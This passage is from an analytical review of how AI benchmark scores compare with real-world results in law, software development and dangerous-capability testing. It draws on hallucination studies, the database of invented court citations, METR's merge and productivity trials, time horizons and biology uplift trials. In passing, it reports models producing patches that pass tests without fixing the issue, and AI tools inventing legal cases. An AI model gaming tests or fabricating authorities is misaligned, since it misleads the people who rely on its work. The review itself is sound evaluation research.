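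The broader definition is more useful to a lawyer, because a real case that doesn't support the argument can also mislead a court, and it is harder to spot. Westlaw's tool, for example, described the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as the opposite of what the Court had decided. But the definition treats one wrong sentence in a long answer the same as an invented case, so it penalises tools that write more. If a tool that writes *L*₀ words per answer has a hallucination rate of *h*₀, and errors are equally likely in every word, then answers of *L* words would have a rate of

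1 − (1 − *h*₀)^(*L*/*L*₀).

Lexis+ AI's answers averaged 219 words, while those from Westlaw's tool averaged 350. If Lexis+ AI's answers were as long as Westlaw's, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26%, so length could explain about half of the gap between the two tools' rates.

The hallucination rates also depend on the mix of questions, which was not a random sample of what lawyers ask. Of the 202 questions, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The false-premise questions don't explain the high rates, because the tools were most accurate on them and often hallucinated on general research questions, including some from a bar exam preparation course.

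Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4. On the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 only had to choose the right option, but Magesh and colleagues graded the tool's whole explanation and its citations. A model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still produce research that a lawyer has to check line by line.

These tools have changed since 2024, so the rates are not estimates for current versions. However, in a case decided in April 2026, in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted providers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, describes the case.

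### Invented cases in court

The best-known example of AI inventing cases is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the fake cases.

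Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. It is not meant to cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

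In the US, about 60% of these cases involve people representing themselves and 40% involve lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). By Vaquill AI's count of the database in October, courts or regulators had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of 587 US cases involving lawyers.

The database also can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores invent fewer cases. Vaquill AI found that the tool was unidentified, or its use only implied, in 466 of those 587 cases. ChatGPT was the most common tool in the rest, but it may also be the one lawyers use most.

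### Why the count gives no error rate

To turn the number of cases into an error rate, researchers would need to know how many filings people prepared with AI. They would also need to know how many errors went unnoticed. The number of cases in the database is roughly

*C* = *N* × *h* × *d* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *h* the share that contain invented material, *d* the share of those in which someone notices it, and *r* the share of noticed errors that lead to a decision the database includes. Only *C* is known.

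Robert reports 462 cases of filings with invented material in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters, and Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If AI-assisted filings rose by half in that period and nothing else changed, the share with invented material would have fallen by 46%. But if judges also became half as likely to write about the problem because it was no longer new, that share would have risen by 8%.

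Fake citations could also have become more likely to be caught, because opposing lawyers now know to look for them and automated citation checkers make this easier. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A rule like this could prevent errors, but it could also lead courts to look for them more often.

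Recent figures are also incomplete. Subtracting the later quarters from the November total leaves about 1,406 cases up to the end of March. On 17 May the database listed only 49 more, although the second quarter eventually had 435. If those 435 were spread evenly over the quarter, the database was still missing about 175 decisions that courts had issued by that date. Counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too, though perhaps not enough to reverse the decline. In April, Charlotin still described the rate as increasing, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

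The count also depends on who collects the cases. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases. The legal research service Lexis had marked 889 decisions as discussing suspect citations, and Westlaw had marked 797. In Britain, the tracker described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

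Charlotin's explanation is still plausible, because lawyers are probably using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use has risen while known cases have fallen, that would suggest fewer invented citations per filing, unless detection or reporting has fallen sharply. It would not show that subtler errors, such as misreading a real case, have become rarer, because courts are less likely to notice them.

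### How many filings involve AI?

Some researchers have tried to estimate the share of court documents drafted with AI by running AI detectors on them. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of four state courts. In the sample from Santa Clara County, the share of complaints that seemed to be drafted with AI rose from close to zero in 2022 to over a third in 2026. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

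The Stanford team calibrated the detectors using filings from Charlotin's database as examples of text that certainly involved AI. They then estimated how many new filings were more like these than like filings from before ChatGPT. This is a sensible solution to the lack of known examples, but it may miss filings by people who use AI carefully and rewrite its output.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) ran a detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal court complaints. The share flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often wrongly flag people whose first language is not English and miss paraphrased AI text. False flags are probably rare here, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the spread of AI. But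 it may have missed paraphrased text, so the true share could be higher than 18%.

Shah and Levy's data contain about 200,000 civil cases a year, excluding those brought by prisoners. People represented themselves in about 17% of cases in 2025. If 18% of those began with an AI-assisted complaint, that would be about 6,000 cases a year, not counting any that lawyers filed. Charlotin's database had only about 720 federal cases in total by June 2026. On this very rough comparison, courts seem to report invented material in only a small minority of AI-assisted cases, but nobody knows how much they miss.

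### What happens to people without lawyers

AI may help people who can't afford a lawyer to bring a case. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005. The share in which someone had no lawyer stayed at about 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8% in 2025. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a complaint mostly needs a clear account of events. There was almost no increase in areas that require sustained expertise, such as patents and securities fraud.

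That pattern is consistent with AI causing the rise, but everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so Shah and Levy had no comparison group. They do not claim that AI was the cause.

Self-represented cases did not finish faster, and their results changed little. They also created more work for the courts. In the second quarter of 2025, the number of documents and other entries that self-represented cases generated in their first 180 days was 158% above its average before AI. People may have been pursuing their claims more effectively, or filing more motions with little merit.

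AI can change how litigants fare even if the overall success rate stays the same, because it can also change who files. In a hypothetical example, 100 people without lawyers file cases and 20 win. With AI, 150 people file. The original 100 now win 24 cases and the 50 newcomers win 6, for a total of 30. The success rate is still 20%, even though AI helped the original group and ten more people won. The rate could also stay the same if AI made the original group's results worse but brought in newcomers with stronger cases.

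Court decisions record some harm to individuals. Charlotin's database includes a Maine dispute between the Federal National Mortgage Association and a person without a lawyer, who cited two invented cases. The court dismissed the complaint and imposed attorney's fees and costs. But the entry doesn't show whether the complaint would have succeeded with real citations.

### Why case results are hard to measure

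None of the trials with law students recorded case results or whether clients were better off. Shah and Levy examined case results but could not compare similar people with and without AI.

One obstacle is that cases can take years, and the quickest ones finish first. Shah and Levy give the example of a court where half the cases take six months and half take 18. The average is a year, but among recently filed cases, only the six-month ones have finished, so cases seem to take half as long as they used to. If quick cases are also more likely to be dismissed, recent results will look worse than they are. Shah and Levy avoid this by comparing only cases that they could have followed for the same length of time, which excludes the newest cases and often the newest models.

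Many disputes settle on private terms, and a settlement can be a good result for one client and a bad one for another. Much legal work never reaches a court, and a well-drafted contract may succeed by preventing a dispute. Law firms must also keep clients' affairs confidential, which makes it harder for researchers to collect outcomes across firms.

In litigation, unlike in most of medicine, one side's gain is often the other's loss. If both sides use AI and both improve, the share of cases that each side wins may not change. Clients could still benefit from lower fees or quicker settlements, but a study of win rates would not measure these benefits.

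A trial is still possible despite these obstacles. Shah and Levy cite experiments in which legal assistance materially improved people's results. A legal aid organisation that can't represent everyone could randomly offer people either an AI assistant with human support or its usual self-help materials. In eviction cases, for example, researchers could record whether each tenant kept the home, how much they owed and whether they missed a deadline. These outcomes matter to tenants and can be measured without a professor judging their paperwork.

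## AI in software development

Comparing AI's benchmark scores with its real-world results is easier in software than in medicine or law, because programmers record every change to their code and projects usually decide within days whether to accept a change. Benchmark scores don't show whether the people who run a project would accept code that passes the tests, or whether using AI saves time when the code has to meet their standards, but researchers have studied both questions.

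### Would the project accept the code?

Maintainers are the programmers who look after an open-source project and decide which changes to merge into its main code. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes, for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, a documentation generator; and pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

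The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated grader. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. It asked them to review each patch as they would in real life, but to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had actually merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. They still rated these patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR used the 68% to adjust the models' results:

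adjusted merge rate = *m* / *g*,

where *m* is the share of a model's attempts that maintainers would merge and *g* is the share of human patches they would merge. If they would merge 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate is 34% / 68% = 50%. A model whose attempts were as acceptable as the human patches would get 100%.

The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. On average, the merge rate was 35 points lower than the pass rate without the adjustment and 24 points lower with it, so the maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. SWE-bench Verified scores therefore greatly overestimated how often a project would accept a model's first attempt.

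The adjustment is based on only 47 human patches, and METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty from this small sample. By a rough calculation, the true share of human patches that maintainers would merge could be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the gap would still be between 18 and 30 points. The reviewers might also have recognised some of the human patches, since the projects had merged them years before. That would raise the human baseline and make the models look worse.

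METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked this on 27 tasks, it found one where the tests had rejected a good patch. With so few tasks, the true rate of such errors could still be almost one in five, and OpenAI's audit found many tests that were too strict. The real gap may therefore be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

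The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some didn't properly fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 95 | What METR noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | The oldest model in the study |
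| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable patches, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the issue |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Fewer patches failed the tests, and more failed only on code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly an improvement in code quality |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same test scores but differed in code quality, which a team choosing between them could have learned from reviewers but not from the benchmark. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also in something the tests don't measure.

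The study's evidence is much weaker on change over time than on level. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. It is therefore unclear whether a rise in SWE-bench scores overstated the rise in acceptable code.

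METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers couldn't run the automated checks they normally rely on, and all the patches came from one scaffold.

Most of the tasks were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average. In an earlier and rougher check, METR (2025) used 18 tasks whose human fixes averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's own staff then reviewed some of the patches that had passed and found none that a project could merge as it stood. The two studies used different reviewers and standards, so they don't prove that the gap grows with the size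 of the task, but long patches are probably harder to accept than short ones.

### Experienced developers who worked more slowly

A patch that needs more work can still save time if fixing it is quicker than writing the code from scratch. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that tested whether AI saves time overall. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

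Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted their work to the project's usual review and recorded how long they spent, including time on changes a reviewer asked for.

Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (2% to 39%). They had expected to take 24% less time, and after the study they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. By these estimates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about two hours and 23 minutes with it, but the developers would think it had taken an hour and 36 minutes. Economics experts had forecast a 39% saving, and machine learning experts a 38% saving.

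The design avoids a weakness of many other studies because the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so the amount of work to be done couldn't depend on whether AI was allowed. Field experiments that Becker and colleagues cite found that AI increased lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests by 14% to 51%, but a developer with AI might write longer code that does the same thing, or split one job into three pull requests.

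The setting also made it hard for AI to help. The developers knew their code very well and worked to high standards, and only 44% had used Cursor before. A beginner or someone starting a new program might have saved time with the same tools. Peng and colleagues, for example, found a 56% speed-up, but the task was to write a very basic web server, a kind of program that appears often in training data.

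### How a good pass rate can cost time

METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and passing review makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. By the arithmetic used earlier for OpenAI's GDPval tasks, letting AI try each task first and redoing the failures by hand saves time only if

*w* > (*M* + *R*) / *H*,

where *w* is the share of attempts that are good enough, *M* the time spent instructing and waiting for the AI, *R* the time spent reviewing its work and *H* the time the task takes by hand.

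If writing instructions and reviewing the result take 30 minutes in total for a two-hour task, at least 25% of attempts must be good enough for the developer to avoid losing time. The table uses the average rates from the merge study.

| Share of attempts that are good enough | Expected time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (passed the tests) | 83 minutes | 31% less |
| 31% (merged, adjusted) | 113 minutes | 6% less |
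| 21% (merged, not adjusted) | 125 minutes | 4% more |

Someone who trusted the test score would expect to save almost a third of the time, but the true effect could be close to zero. The 30-minute figure is invented, and real developers rarely discard a nearly finished patch, so this example only illustrates how a modest gap in quality can eliminate a large expected saving.

### The follow-up that lost its comparison group

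METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

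Both newer intervals include zero effect. METR nevertheless thinks the true saving was probably larger than these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, because the coin flip might require them to work without AI.

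The choice of tasks submitted to a trial can substantially change the result. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The quality of the work may also have differed, since some developers said they wrote more documentation or tests in one condition than in the other.

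METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter says that newer models seemed to speed developers up materially, but it calls this type of trial unreliable. AI had probably begun to save these developers time by late 2025, but the trial can't establish how much. It also can't establish that better models caused all of the change, because the returning developers had had months to learn how to use them.

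METR plans to make more use of questionnaires, which are easy to run. But developers in the first trial misjudged even whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, after doing the work themselves. Without recorded times to check it against, a reported saving of 20% could reflect a much larger or smaller saving, or even a slowdown.

### Other ways to measure the benefit

One way to measure how much AI helps people is to give every participant AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

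Participants in such a study all use AI and can't hold back the tasks that suit it best. This makes the study more trustworthy than the second trial for comparing models, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The pilot also used only one task, and a script's running time is easy to measure and improve by trial and error, while much of a programmer's work has no comparable measure.

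Companies can also study records of real sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People in every major occupation got what they wanted from coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did. People who knew more about the subject of their task succeeded more often.

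Anthropic counted a session as successful if there was evidence such as passing tests or committed work. This is close to SWE-bench's standard, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches that met SWE-bench's standard. An accountant who asks for a small program may also have an easier task than an engineer, and may not notice if the code is hard to maintain. The result is good evidence that people without programming jobs can now get working software. It is much weaker evidence of that software's quality, and without a comparison group it can't show how much time anyone saved.

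### More code, but little more finished work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) is the largest study of companies. It uses records of about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared how each firm changed after adopting it with how firms that hadn't yet adopted it changed over the same period. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all firms. It assumes that, without AI, the adopters would have changed in the same way as the other firms. They argue that this is plausible because the timing of adoption often depended on how long legal and security approval took. They looked separately at assistants, which suggest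 code as a programmer types, and agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | Small increase, within chance | Small increase, within chance |

All three increases in code were statistically significant for agents, but only the increase in commits was significant for assistants. The results for agents rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished work. The tasks didn't seem to have become bigger either, judging by a model's predictions of how long each would take an engineer.

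Chen and Stratton attribute this to a bottleneck in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This fits METR's merge study, where much of the code that passed its tests was not ready to merge.

A team can finish no more changes than it can review. If it writes *W* changes a week, has *T* hours for review and needs *t* hours for each, it finishes at most

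min(*W*, *T* / *t*).

Suppose a team writes 100 code changes a week, each of which takes an hour to review. With 110 hours available for review, the team can review them all. With AI agents it writes 123 changes, but each review now takes 1.1 hours, so reviewers still get through only 100. In practice, some programmers would switch from writing to reviewing, or use AI for the reviews, so the bottleneck may not last.

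The percentages may overstate the gap. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and some of the increase may be padding. Flat output would also be a gain if fewer engineers produced it. Chen and Stratton found no clear change in the number of engineers, but their estimate can't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. A weaker objection is that many employees of an adopting firm may not use the tools, since this would lower the estimates for code and finished work alike.

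A Chinese news report, DeepTech's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026), describes a larger gap in an MIT study that tracked 100,000 developers, where code increased 17-fold but software increased only about 30%. The 17-fold figure probably reflects a different comparison from the one between firms, but in both cases code increased more than software.

### After the code goes live

These studies stop measuring outcomes early. METR's merge study ends with a reviewer's decision, and its trials end when the developer finishes the task. Chen and Stratton count a task as finished once the code is in use. A bug that appears three months later, a security hole or a function that nobody can understand wouldn't lower any of these measures.

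Such problems could cancel out a saving in time. If AI saves *s* minutes on a change and each later defect takes *c* minutes to find and fix, the saving disappears when the chance of a defect rises by

*s* / *c*.

If AI saves 20 minutes and each defect takes five hours to fix, a rise of about 7 percentage points in the defect rate would cancel the saving. For security flaws, *c* must also include the harm to users, which may far exceed the work of repairing them. AI could also reduce defects by writing tests that a programmer would have skipped or by finding old bugs.

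The available evidence on this is indirect. Maintainers who reject working code because it is too long or ignores conventions are mostly trying to avoid later problems, so their rejections are some sign of higher maintenance costs. The extra revisions that Chen and Stratton observed could mean that AI-written code was worse, but they also show that reviewers were catching problems before release. Neither finding gives a defect rate. To get one, researchers would have to follow comparable AI-assisted and human-written changes for months and count the repairs, security reports and reversals.

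### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long each takes. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

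*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

A user who needs a higher success rate can rely on a model only for shorter tasks. If *β* is 1, for example, a model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to two hours. The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks that took 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

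*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

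That is very fast progress, and unlikely to be an accident of the method. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

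A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon is harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

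A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can take over three days of a programmer's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people timed on them had no special knowledge of the code, so METR compares them to new employees or contractors. A programmer who has worked on a project for five years might do the same task in much less time. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of running tests.

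METR's November report included some tasks that are hard to score, and models did less well on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

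### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies now use their own agents for much of their programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October, agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Because staff wanted these tasks done, this success rate is closer to a real-world outcome than any benchmark score is.

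The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models to users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) highlights the second result as a 75% failure rate on complex coding. No single benchmark score could have predicted both figures, even though both came from staff at one company using the same agents.

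Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a report with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which explained how the company measures success. An AI agent classified each session and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. The success rates excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention by a researcher, so counting successes alone would exaggerate what agents could do unaided.

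OpenAI's figures look far worse than METR's. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, the length at which they succeed half the time is probably two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is wider at 80% success, where Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

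The difference is large, but part of it may come from the measurements. Naam estimated some of the benchmark horizons by converting scores on a general index of AI capability into task lengths, rather than taking them directly from METR. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might also take a newcomer a day, and METR's times come from people who are more like newcomers, so the same task would count as much longer on METR's scale. Some of the researchers' requests may have been vague or impossible, whereas METR checks that its tasks can be done. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

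Even if newcomers took three times as long as OpenAI's researchers, METR's horizon would still be about three times OpenAI's at 50% success. The remaining gap could easily be due to unclear goals, missing context and results that are hard to check. For a manager who wants to know how often an agent will finish an ordinary task alone, OpenAI's 46% is a better starting point than METR's horizon, at least in a company similar to OpenAI.

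### Are newer models closing the gap?

It still seems unclear how well passing tests predicts whether a project will accept code from the models of 2026. The newest model in METR's merge study dates from September 2025, and the study doesn't appear to have been repeated with later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's better code quality is a hopeful sign, and current agents can revise their work after a review, which the study didn't allow. But AI developers have had more time to train models to pass tests, which doesn't necessarily make the models' code easier to accept.

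The second METR trial, the comparison between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, and the doubling of OpenAI's success rate all suggest that the tools have become more useful. None of them shows whether usefulness has kept pace with benchmark scores. OpenAI's success rate can't rise above 100%, for example, while a time horizon can keep doubling, so it isn't obvious how to compare their growth.

The most ambitious attempt to measure the overall effect has a related problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and interviews to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating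 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.)

A doubling would far exceed any effect in the trials with developers or the data from 718 firms. Anthropic's staff have stronger models and use them more intensively, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the public part of the case relies largely on an index of benchmark scores. The index can show that Anthropic's models are improving faster on benchmarks, but it isn't independent evidence that those gains carry over to real work.

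## What capability tests say about dangerous use

AI developers also test how much damage people could do with a model. A high score on these tests is a warning, but it supports a conclusion about real harm only if success on the test carries over to the real world. Researchers can't let a serious attack happen in order to study it, so they measure safer substitutes, such as how well a model attacks a simulated network or how much it helps beginners in a laboratory.

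### From test results to safeguards

Under their safety frameworks, the leading AI companies strengthen protections when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

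Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is more permissive in these areas, but Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic uses more than one score to decide whether a model has reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newer system card on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two scientific scenarios. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the other. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The corresponding estimate for the earlier Claude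 Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

The estimates of time saved are weak evidence of uplift, because people have to guess how long the work would have taken without the model. In METR's first trial, experienced programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had actually slowed them down. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that the exercise would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Fixing a number beforehand would make the decision easier to check, though nobody knows which feasibility score corresponds to a real danger. The thresholds also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated one for novel biological and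 chemical weapons.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as Critical, its highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level, so it increased testing of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) later confirmed the rating, and the company released the model with stronger protections. OpenAI acted before it had established that the model was dangerous, whereas a hospital would normally want evidence that a new tool helps before relying on it.

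### Beginners in a real laboratory

Language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All the participants had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which block risky requests, were off.

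Participants worked on five tasks without human guidance. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks, which the researchers chose to represent skills that could be misused. Staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
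| Succeeded at cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. A panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. The panel overestimated both success rates and how much AI would help.

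The trial tested a common inference from written test scores, that a model with expert knowledge can make a beginner much more capable. It couldn't test whether a given score predicts a particular success rate in the laboratory, because the two are in different units. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer.

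The secondary results were more favourable to AI. Participants with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The difference in cell culture success was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and make progress, but it did not clearly help them finish. As in the Kenyan clinics, a process measure improved more clearly than the final outcome.

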